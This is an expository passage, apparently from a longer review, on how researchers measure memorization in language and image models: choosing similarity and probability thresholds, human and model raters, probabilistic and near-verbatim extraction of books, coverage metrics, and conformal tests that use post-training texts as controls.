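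The other method gives each page 384 bits and counts how many agree between two pages, with a threshold of 372. Its precision, by contrast, fell at higher scores, from 0.62 for pairs that scored 372 to 375 to between 0.37 and 0.47 for pairs that scored above 375. Pairs of pages that differ only in their web address, which the rubric treats as duplicates, tended to score just above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 376 would have removed these pairs and lowered overall precision from 0.50 to about 0.4. A researcher without human labels for each range of scores would have had no reason to suspect the drop.

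A few websites also caused many of the errors. One was a British business directory whose pages share about 1,000 words and differ in one to five, including the phone number that people visit the page to find. Pairs from this directory made up about 9% of those that the second method flagged, and all of those the evaluator checked were wrong. Both methods had a precision of at least 0.86 for pages on different sites and at most 0.36 for pages on the same site. A precision figure from one collection may therefore be badly wrong for another with a different mix of sources.

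Henzinger got better results by keeping only the shingle matches that also scored fairly high on the other method. She chose the cut-off for that second score using half of the labelled pairs and tested it on the rest, where precision was 0.79. Separating the halves matters because a cut-off usually performs better on the labels used to choose it than on new ones.

### Rating images from 0 to 5

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close a pair was to the cutoff, so some researchers ask for a rating instead. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, collected 40,000 pairs for a task they call ICDiff. They took users' prompts that resembled the captions of existing images, generated images from those prompts, and paired each output with the existing image whose caption resembled its prompt. Ten trained labellers rated the pairs from 0 for no replication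 to 5 for total replication. Each labeller took 4,000 pairs and set aside about 600 difficult ones, which the group decided by vote.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 15.9% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 6.9% |

Even when people rate every pair, someone still has to choose a threshold. The copying rate is 7% if only level 5 counts as copying, about 25% with level 4 included, and 50% with level 3 as well. Wang and colleagues counted levels 4 and 5 as copying.

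They then compared the ratings with automatic scores on 4,000 of the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with the rating:

| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4V as a rater | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues' model, trained on the other 36,000 pairs | 0.56 |

SSCD does worse than CLIP here, although it was far better at finding reused material in Somepalli and colleagues' tests. The labellers seem to have had a broader idea of copying. For example, Wang and colleagues present a full-body picture of the film character Groot as a genuine match for an image that shows only his face. SSCD isn't designed to match new pictures of the same subject.

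SSCD scores differ greatly from human judgement even for the clearest cases. Wang and colleagues confirmed 100 pairs at the highest level of similarity for each of seven image generators, and each generator's average SSCD score was between 0.12 and 0.30. The common threshold of 0.5 would probably miss most of these pairs.

Using their own model, Wang and colleagues estimate that between 10.9% and 20.2% of images from six well-known generators replicate an image in a collection of 12 million. Somepalli and colleagues found rates of 1–2% with SSCD. The two studies used different generators and prompts, but Wang and colleagues' broader definition of replication probably explains much of the gap. Their higher figures also depend on a model that agrees only moderately with human ratings.

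### Do people supply the missing meaning?

Defining a copy as whatever most ordinary people would call a copy may not give a threshold a clear meaning. US copyright law uses a similar test, asking whether an ordinary observer would find two works substantially similar. But according to Balganesh and colleagues, "substantial" could reasonably mean anything from "non-trivial" to "highly", and jurors get little guidance on it. The federal appeals court for the western states once wrote model jury instructions on this question and later withdrew them as unhelpful.

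The rated datasets have the same problem. People can apply a rule fairly consistently, but they can't tell from the pairs alone which rule to apply. Henzinger's evaluator couldn't decide whether two copies of a form with different values are duplicates, because the answer depends on why someone wants to know.

Human judgement is still useful once a researcher has chosen the purpose, because it turns an arbitrary score into a probability, such as Diff's 22.5%, that a reader can weigh against the consequences of a mistake. If careful raters split evenly on the pairs near a threshold, the researcher should report the memorization rate with a range.

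### Settling on a number by eye

Most thresholds rest on much less evidence. Barbero and colleagues chose their 0.95 for text embeddings by reading examples. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about doing the same for images in *FineVision*, a collection of 24 million examples for training models that handle both images and text. They used SSCD to find repeated images and images that also occur in 66 public tests, and report that they "settled on" 0.95 "after manual tuning".

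The measure makes errors near the 0.95 threshold. Charts made from the same template but with different numbers scored just above it, while some hand drawings that should have matched scored just below. Wiedmann and colleagues describe choosing one threshold for many kinds of image as a balancing act. They left the flagged images in the published collection because a high score doesn't prove that an example is contaminated.

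Reading examples is a sensible way to find a starting point, and a researcher who knows the purpose may choose well, but it gives no error rates. Wiedmann and colleagues report that 1.02% of FineVision overlaps with the tests, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% for three similar collections. If one collection contains more charts than another, false alarms could account for part of the difference, and a reader can't tell how much. A few hundred labelled pairs, split between charts, drawings and photographs, would make this much easier to estimate. At half a minute each, one person could label 400 pairs in less than three and a half hours.

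### Language models as raters

A language model can apply a rubric to millions of pairs, which people can't. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, followed Wang and colleagues' ratings better than any ready-made embedding did, and newer models may do better. But the results depend on the wording of the instructions, as they did in Meeus and colleagues' test on code.

A model's ratings can also look reasonable without being useful. Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate every question and answer in FineVision from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and formatting. Training without the low-rated ones generally didn't produce better models.

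A researcher who wants to replace human raters with a model can have the model and two people label the same pairs, using the same rubric and without seeing the similarity scores. If the model agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, including on pairs near the threshold, it can reasonably label the rest. Swapping the order of the two items and rewording the prompt shows how many of the model's labels depend on those details. Asking the same model three times doesn't replace three raters, because it may repeat the same mistake. Researchers need to repeat the check for each new model or kind of data.

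The human labels can also correct the model's total. Suppose the model flags a share *q* of all pairs, finds a share *r* of the real copies, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The true share of copies is then

$$\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If the model flags 10% of pairs, finds 90% of the copies and has a false positive rate of 5%, the true share of copies is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. This correction is sensitive to the false positive rate when copies are rare. If that rate is measured as 5% on 200 human-labelled pairs that aren't copies, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the corrected share would then range from 9.1% down to 2.4%.

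## Choosing how outputs are generated and counted

A similarity threshold determines whether one output counts as a copy of one training text. But a model can continue the same prompt in many ways, and only some of the continuations may be copies. Researchers must therefore also choose which outputs to examine, how likely a copy must be before a training passage counts as memorized, and what to divide the count by.

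### One output, many outputs or a probability

Greedy decoding needs little compute and makes the test easy to repeat. However, taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the training data contains "The ferry leaves the old harbour at nine" and the prompt is "The ferry leaves the". The model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.5 and "old" a probability of 0.4. After "old", it continues with "harbour at nine" 90% of the time, so the training sentence has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. No sentence that continues with "harbour" has a probability above 0.2. Greedy decoding chooses "harbour" and misses the memorized sentence, even though it is the most probable completion.

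Greedy decoding can also make a copy look more likely than it is. If every token of a 50-token suffix is the model's first choice and has a probability of 85%, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time. A model that samples its tokens, as most products do, would produce it about once in 3,400 tries.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the single greedy output with repeated attempts. They count a passage as extractable if *n* attempts have at least a probability *p* of producing the exact suffix at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*<sub>z</sub>, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*<sub>z</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges this to give the number of attempts needed:

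$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the earlier passage from *The Great Gatsby*, where *p*<sub>z</sub> is 0.143, reaching a 95% chance of at least one exact copy requires 20 attempts. If *p*<sub>z</sub> is 0.001, it requires 2,995 attempts.

Nobody has to make those attempts to find *p*<sub>z</sub>. The researcher gives the model the prefix and the true suffix together, reads off the probability of each suffix token given everything before it, and multiplies:

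$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(z_t\mid \text{prefix},\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token of the suffix, and *T* is the number of tokens in the suffix, usually 50. The calculation takes one pass through the model and about as much compute as generating a greedy output. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots typically don't have.

### A second threshold

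Almost any suffix has some tiny probability, so this method needs a minimum probability as well as a similarity threshold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set the minimum probability at 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. This is stricter than it sounds, because to reach 0.1% over 50 tokens, the model has to give the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%.

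Cooper and colleagues checked this threshold on books published after Meta had finished training its Llama models. They divided one of these books, a novel, into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no suffix in it had a probability as high as 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, so the threshold could have been a trillion times lower without producing a false positive on this novel. They kept it high because they preferred missing some memorized passages to risking false positives, and because justifying a lower threshold would have required many more checks of this kind.

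The threshold is also stricter for longer suffixes. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.5% and passes the 0.1% threshold, while a 100-token suffix, at 0.0027%, fails. A researcher who doubles the suffix length and keeps the same threshold will find less memorization in the same model.

The right minimum probability depends on the purpose, just as the similarity threshold does. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as evidence that a passage is stored in the model, and they suggest that copyright law might need a different number. If somebody has to send thousands of prompts to get one copy, the practical risk may be small. But if a million people send the same prompt, a probability of 0.1% means about a thousand copies.

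### Adding up every near-copy

So far, *p*<sub>z</sub> covers only the exact suffix. In their 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues wanted the chance that a model produces any continuation close enough to count as a copy. They chose a distance *d*, such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance ε, and defined the set of all acceptable continuations:

$$B_\varepsilon(z)=\{v : d(v,z)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad p_{z,\varepsilon}=\sum_{v\in B_\varepsilon(z)}\Pr(v\mid\text{prefix})$$

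Here *z* is the true suffix and *v* is any continuation of the same length. When ε is 0, the set contains only *z*, so the sum is *p*<sub>z</sub>.

The difficulty is the size of the set. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 50 × 31,999, or about 1.6 million, ways to replace one token in a 50-token suffix. With up to two replacements there are about 1.25 trillion continuations, and with up to five there are about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup>, before counting any insertions or deletions. Each continuation would need its own pass through the model. Nearly all of them are implausible, such as a sentence with "jazz" in place of "the", and add almost nothing to the total.

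The obvious alternative is to sample many continuations and count the share that fall within the tolerance. This works on average, but small probabilities take a lot of samples. With *M* samples, the standard error as a share of the true probability *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pM}}$$

For a passage right at the 0.1% threshold, reducing this error to 10% takes 100,000 samples. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy takes about 3,000.

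Cooper and colleagues used a modified beam search instead. It works as follows:

1. Start from the prefix and keep the 20 likeliest first tokens.
2. Extend each of the 20 partial continuations with its own 40 likeliest next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and calculate the probability of each.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat.
4. At the last token, keep all 800, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

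The result is a lower bound on *p*<sub>z,ε</sub> because every continuation in the sum is a near-copy with an exactly calculated probability, and any that the search missed could only raise the total. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, or roughly ten times as much as generating one greedy output. If a passage's near-copies have a total probability of 1%, 20 random samples have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

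For the *Gatsby* passage, the probabilities of the three continuations described earlier add up to 0.3579. The full search, allowing up to five edits, found other near-copies that raised the total to 0.716. Llama 1 13B therefore produces a recognisable copy of this passage at least 7 times out of 10, although the standard test scores the passage as not memorized.

A search that keeps only 20 candidates at each step will probably keep the copies, because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can't contain many unlikely tokens. If ten of its tokens had a probability of 50% or less, the continuation's probability could not exceed 0.5<sup>10</sup>, which is just under 0.1%. At least 41 of the 50 tokens must therefore have a probability above 50%, which makes each the model's first choice. A continuation whose probability stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%, at every step always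 survives. To drop it, the search would have to find 20 others at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

Both arguments apply to single continuations. If a total probability of 0.1% is spread over thousands of very unlikely variants, the search may miss most of it. For one *Gatsby* passage with a total probability of about 1%, Cooper and colleagues found that the bound captured 89% of the estimate from a large sampling run, which is reassuring but covers only a single passage.

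### The same passages under four rules

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt. The table shows the share of passages that count as extractable:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits multiplies the greedy exact-match rate by 2.7. Counting by probability while still requiring an exact match multiplies it by 2.3. Together, the two changes multiply it by 4.2, less than the product of 6.2, presumably because many passages qualify under either change alone. In this experiment, how outputs were generated mattered nearly as much as the similarity threshold, so a paper that reports only its threshold omits much of what determines its rate.

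The figures in the bottom row come from the beam search and are slightly too low. For exact matches, the one-pass calculation gives 1.61%, or 161 passages, 19 of which the search missed. We can't do the same calculation for near-copies, but 2.57% is probably too low as well.

The higher rates don't seem to come from false alarms. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after the training data ended, and the loosest rule flagged only five. Those five contained standard wording or quotations that were online before the cutoff, such as a description of how Philippine provincial boards hold elections.

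Here too, no fixed multiplier converts the rate under one rule into the rate under another, because the ratio varies with the model and the text. For OLMo 2 13B on the same articles, the loosest rule gives 1.88% and the strictest 0.33%, a factor of 5.7. For Pythia 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, the rates are 7.80% and 3.84%, a factor of 2. The factor is probably smaller there because the large Pythia models tended to reproduce memorized emails exactly.

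### Larger models and the undercount

Cooper and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. They started a new 100-token passage every 20 characters, which gave 13,390 overlapping passages.

| Rule | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output, exact | 0.47% | 0.79% | 7.24% |
| Probability of at least 0.1%, exact | 1.21% | 2.46% | 20.91% |
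| Probability of at least 0.1%, up to five edits | 1.79% | 4.00% | 32.29% |

The last row corresponds to 240, 535 and 4,324 passages. The number that qualify only because of the tolerance grows 21-fold, from 76 with the smallest model to 1,606 with the largest, which has 10 times as many parameters. With the largest model, these passages had an average near-copy probability of 8.6%, or 86 times the threshold, and the highest was 86%. For about 80% of them, the search found no exact copy. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differs from the book only in the spacing around a dash.

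Cooper and colleagues conclude that exact matching undercounts by more as models grow. This is true of the number of missed passages but less clear for their share. The exact rule misses 32% of the extractable passages with the smallest model and 37% with the largest, while greedy exact matching finds roughly a quarter of them at both sizes. Most of the growth in the undercount comes from increased memorization. All rows of the table lead to the same conclusion about whether the larger model memorized more, but they give different estimates of how much of the book is at risk.

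The choice of book affects the result even more than the choice of rule. Under the exact probability rule, the 70-billion-parameter model could reproduce 20.91% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* but only 0.31% from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

### Dividing by passages or by the length of a book

An average over many books can hide such differences. Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books on which Meta had trained it. The same model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average of 0.6% could come from a model that has memorized 0.6% of every book, or from one that has memorized one book in 200 completely and 0.1% of each of the others.

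Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured each book separately. They took a 100-token passage every 10 characters and calculated the probability of its last 50 tokens given the first 50. Their measure, extraction coverage, is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{characters inside at least one suffix with } p_z\ge\tau}{\text{all characters in the book}}$$

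Coverage can be much higher than the share of passages that are extractable. If a suffix is about 200 characters long, each character lies inside about 20 different suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them is extractable. In the extreme case, where exactly every twentieth suffix is extractable, only 5% of passages count but coverage is close to 100%. Testing so many starting points is reasonable because outsiders don't know how the developer divided the book into training sequences. But a coverage figure from one study and a passage rate from another measure different things, even if researchers describe both as the percentage of a book that a model has memorized.

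Coverage also depends on the minimum probability τ. The table gives results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its use of his books:

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
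| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual minimum of 0.1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* by Llama 3.1 70B is about 96%, and raising the threshold to 50% more than halves it. For *Sandman Slim*, the threshold changes which model appears to have memorized more, although the amounts of text are tiny. But Llama 3.1 70B's coverage differs greatly between the two books at every threshold.

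The prompts limit what can be concluded from any of these numbers. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. High coverage also doesn't mean that someone without the book could get it out of the model, since the test supplies the preceding text each time. Cooper and colleagues showed separately that this is possible for *Harry Potter*, by having Llama 3.1 70B generate nearly the whole book from its first few words. The output had a similarity of 0.992 to the original.

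### Joining matches in a long output

Researchers who study commercial models usually see only the text that comes back. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models from 2025, asking each to continue a book from its opening and then to keep going. The result was one long output per book, which could contain copied passages, small changes and invented scenes. They couldn't require an exact match over so much text, so they measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact passages:

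1. **Find the shared runs.** Locate the longest run of words that the book and the output have in common, then repeat the search in the text before it and after it.
2. **Close the smallest gaps.** Join neighbouring runs if at most 2 words separate them in either text, then discard anything with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. **Close larger gaps.** Join what remains across gaps of up to 10 words, then discard anything with fewer than 100 matching words.
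4. **Divide.** Add up the matching words, leaving out the words in the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

The gaps must also have nearly the same length in both texts, which prevents the procedure from joining unrelated passages. Ahmed and colleagues call the result near-verbatim recall.

This procedure has several thresholds of its own, and they interact. Suppose an output shares four runs with a book, of 12, 30, 25 and 40 words. The second and third gaps are 6 and 9 words long, and the table shows what happens for two lengths of the first gap:

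| First gap | Left after step 2 | Left after step 3 | Words counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 42, 25 and 40 | 107 | 107 |
| 3 words | 30, 25 and 40 | None, since 95 is below 100 | 0 |

Changing two more words reduces the count from 107 to zero. Ahmed and colleagues accept such losses because they want to be sure that whatever remains was memorized. A hundred matching words is well above the usual minimum of 50 tokens (about 38 words). The measure also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order, and counts a passage only once if the model repeats it.

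Near-verbatim recall of the first Harry Potter book was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that extracted the most. GPT-4.1 also stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% is text from one chapter as a share of the whole book.

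A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that book is much longer, so the copied text was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's copying is about three times as serious by percentage but slightly less serious by word count. The share of the output that was copied is a third measure. If the output with 3,200 copied words had been 8,000 words long, that share would have been 40%. This matters to a user who wants to know whether the text is original, but the book's author may care more about the share of the book that was copied.

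### Pooling many outputs

Some researchers combine matches from many outputs before dividing by the length of the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on copyrighted books, does this and reports coverage of up to 85–90%. The researchers fine-tuned commercial and open models on one author's books, then gave them detailed summaries of excerpts from other books and asked them to write out each excerpt. They generated 100 outputs per excerpt and counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in any of those outputs.

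Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. Five-word runs such as "two cups on the table" are common in English, and one match counts everywhere the phrase occurs in the book. Pooling also makes accidental matches much more likely, because every output is another opportunity for a common phrase to appear. Of the 243 book-model combinations, 24 had coverage between 20% and 51%, although no single output from those 24 shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

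The summaries may also have supplied some of the matching words. The researchers removed any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt. But a model can still take names and events from a summary and put them in the most natural order, which may also be the book's order.

Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies described above, which use much longer matches, so Cooper has a stake in this dispute. But some of the paper's single outputs contained hundreds of consecutive words from a book, up to about 460, and Cooper accepts these as genuine extraction. Short matches could also support a claim of memorization if researchers knew how many to expect by chance.

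The researchers did run one comparison, training the models on artificial stories instead of real books. GPT-4o's outputs still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, compared with 6.3% before any extra training. The researchers called this near-zero extraction because long copied passages had almost disappeared. Cooper replies that 19.4% coverage can't count as near zero in this comparison and as memorizing a fifth of a book in the main results. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how much coverage to expect without any memorization.

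## Setting the threshold with material the model never saw

Researchers can also set the threshold using books published after a model's training, because the scores of these unseen texts show how high a text can score just by being predictable. A score is evidence of memorization only if unseen texts rarely reach it.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test. They show why the test is needed with two procedures that seem to work until tested on unseen text. In the simpler one, they asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat a passage word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also with 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training.

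The other procedure comes from a published definition of memorization, which counts a sentence as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed version of this rule, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did, because Brunson's line also passes and could not have been in the training data.

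### The conformal test

The test compares each text in question, the candidate, with matched controls. These are unseen texts that resemble the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. It works as follows:

1. Choose the model, the prompts, the decoding method, the score and an acceptable false positive rate *α*, all before looking at any scores.
2. Score *N* matched controls.
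3. Score the candidate in exactly the same way, and count the controls that score at least as high.
4. Calculate the p-value, and claim memorization if it is no higher than *α*.

For a candidate *s*, the p-value is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

The added 1s count the candidate itself, so the p-value is the candidate's rank among all *N* + 1 texts, divided by *N* + 1.

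Suppose a researcher has 99 controls and accepts a false positive rate of 5%. Each control's score is the probability the model assigns to its exact suffix. The six highest scores, invented for this example, are 0.0300, 0.0080, 0.0021, 0.0009, 0.0004 and 0.0003.

| Candidate's score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Claim memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 1 | 2/100 = 0.02 | Yes |
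| 0.0006 | 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.0004 | 5 | 6/100 = 0.06 | No |

The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest control score, 0.0004, and a candidate must score above it. In general, the threshold is the *K*-th highest control score, where *K* is *α*(*N* + 1) rounded down.

This limits false positives. Suppose the candidate is an unseen text that the researcher picked in the same way as the controls. It is then one of 100 similar texts and is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make the test stricter.

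The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the lowest possible false positive rate is 1%, and the candidate must score higher than every control to meet it. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. For 95% of sets of 99 controls, the resulting threshold has a true false positive rate between about 1.7% and 10%. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate a range of 0.03% to 0.2%.

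The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen texts at 5% should expect about 50 false claims. To keep the chance of making even one false claim across 5,000 candidates at 0.1%, a researcher would need about five million controls.

As with any failed extraction, a candidate that fails the test may still be memorized.

The threshold's accuracy depends on how good the controls are. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the real false positive rate will be higher than the stated one. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the researcher will miss memorized texts. Sometimes no good match exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a researcher would have to use other recent mysteries and report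 the substitution.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the experiment on short passages described earlier. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

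| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold at a false positive rate near 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Corrected memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor of 0.04% is 2 in 5,001, calculated with the same formula as the p-value. It comes from a single reproduced control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the real floor is probably lower.

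With greedy decoding, the model seems to reproduce ten times as many short suffixes as long ones. The false positive rate is 46 times higher for the short suffixes, but subtracting each length's rate still leaves 5.70% for the short suffixes and 0.70% for the long ones. The researcher can't adjust the false positive rates, because greedy decoding either reproduces a text or doesn't.

To compare the two lengths at the same false positive rate, Cooper and colleagues used the probability of the exact suffix as the score. They then subtracted the share of texts that would pass without any memorization:

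$$\hat M=\hat G-\alpha_N$$

Here *Ĝ* is the share of training texts above the threshold, and *α*<sub>N</sub> is the false positive rate that the controls support, *K*/(*N* + 1). Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 95% to pass the threshold. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost always have a negligible probability, so a probability of about 1 in 112,000 is enough. At equal false positive rates, the longer suffixes provide evidence of memorization for more than twice as many texts. They also did so for more texts at every other rate Cooper and colleagues tried.

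Even 2.64% is too low, because 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. These controls matter most at the strictest setting, a false positive rate of 0.02%, where a candidate has to score higher than every control. Removing them raised the corrected rate at that setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Ten of the twelve were among the highest-scoring controls, where a researcher would naturally look for contamination. Researchers should remove a control only when they find an earlier source for its text, because removing controls merely for scoring high would lower the threshold until almost anything looked memorized.

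The researcher still has to choose the false positive rate, and that choice can change the comparison between models. The table shows the corrected rates for three sizes of OLMo 2 on 50-token suffixes, without the contaminated controls:

| False positive rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

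At the 0.1% setting, the two larger models are indistinguishable, while at 10% the largest is clearly ahead. Looser settings also count texts with weaker signs of memorization, so they may come closer to the true total. But for the largest model, about 30% of the texts that pass at 10% would be expected to pass without memorization, compared with about 2% at 0.1%. A small mismatch between candidates and controls would also distort the result more at 10%. Researchers who want to claim that particular texts are memorized should therefore use the 0.1% setting.

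### Memorized but not extractable

A researcher can find out how much of a particular book a model has memorized by comparing that book with a newer one by the same author that was not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues did this for four books in Llama 3.1's training data. For each pair, they calculated the probability of every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books, then set the threshold at the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

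First they removed passages where the newer book quotes older material. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and such a well-known poem could push the threshold close to 1. They used Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person verified each one before removing it.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on three of the books:

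| Book | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 31.3% | 28.4% |

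Only one suffix in the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold of 10<sup>−24</sup>, which shows that the method doesn't flag a book just because it is older.

The thresholds are stricter than they look. A probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> for a 50-token suffix means that the model gives the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of 38%. With an average of 20%, the suffix would have a probability of about 10<sup>−35</sup>.

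This comparison is less rigorous than the conformal test. Overlapping suffixes share most of their text, so they aren't independent controls, and the highest score in one newer book doesn't give a false positive rate. Another novel by Dan Brown might contain a more predictable sentence. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, though, more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* still counts as memorized, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

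Most of this memorized text will never appear in an output. Somebody would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts for a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues use 100,000 attempts per passage as an example of a realistic limit. Within that limit, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is exactly reproducible, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed.

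They therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if its score exceeds a threshold set with matched controls and a fixed procedure produces it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. Many texts meet just one condition. A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> can be memorized without being extractable. A model can easily produce the numbers from 1 to 100, but that doesn't show that it memorized any particular document.

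The 12.3% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know what users might see. Someone arguing that a model's weights contain a copy of the book, as GEMA successfully argued about song lyrics in Munich, has more reason to cite the 68.5%. That case would be much harder to win than GEMA's, because the Munich judges had lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple questions.

The number of attempts and the search method are also choices. The beam search described earlier recovered exact passages, covering 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code*, that 100,000 random attempts would probably miss.

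### Can models complete texts they never saw?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* challenges the idea that reproducing a text shows it was in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and it reproduced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted these 50-token passages from the data, retrained the model from scratch and gave it the same prompts.

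They repeated this with stricter filters, which also deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages:

| What they deleted | Training data left | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the whole passage | 99.95% | 40% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
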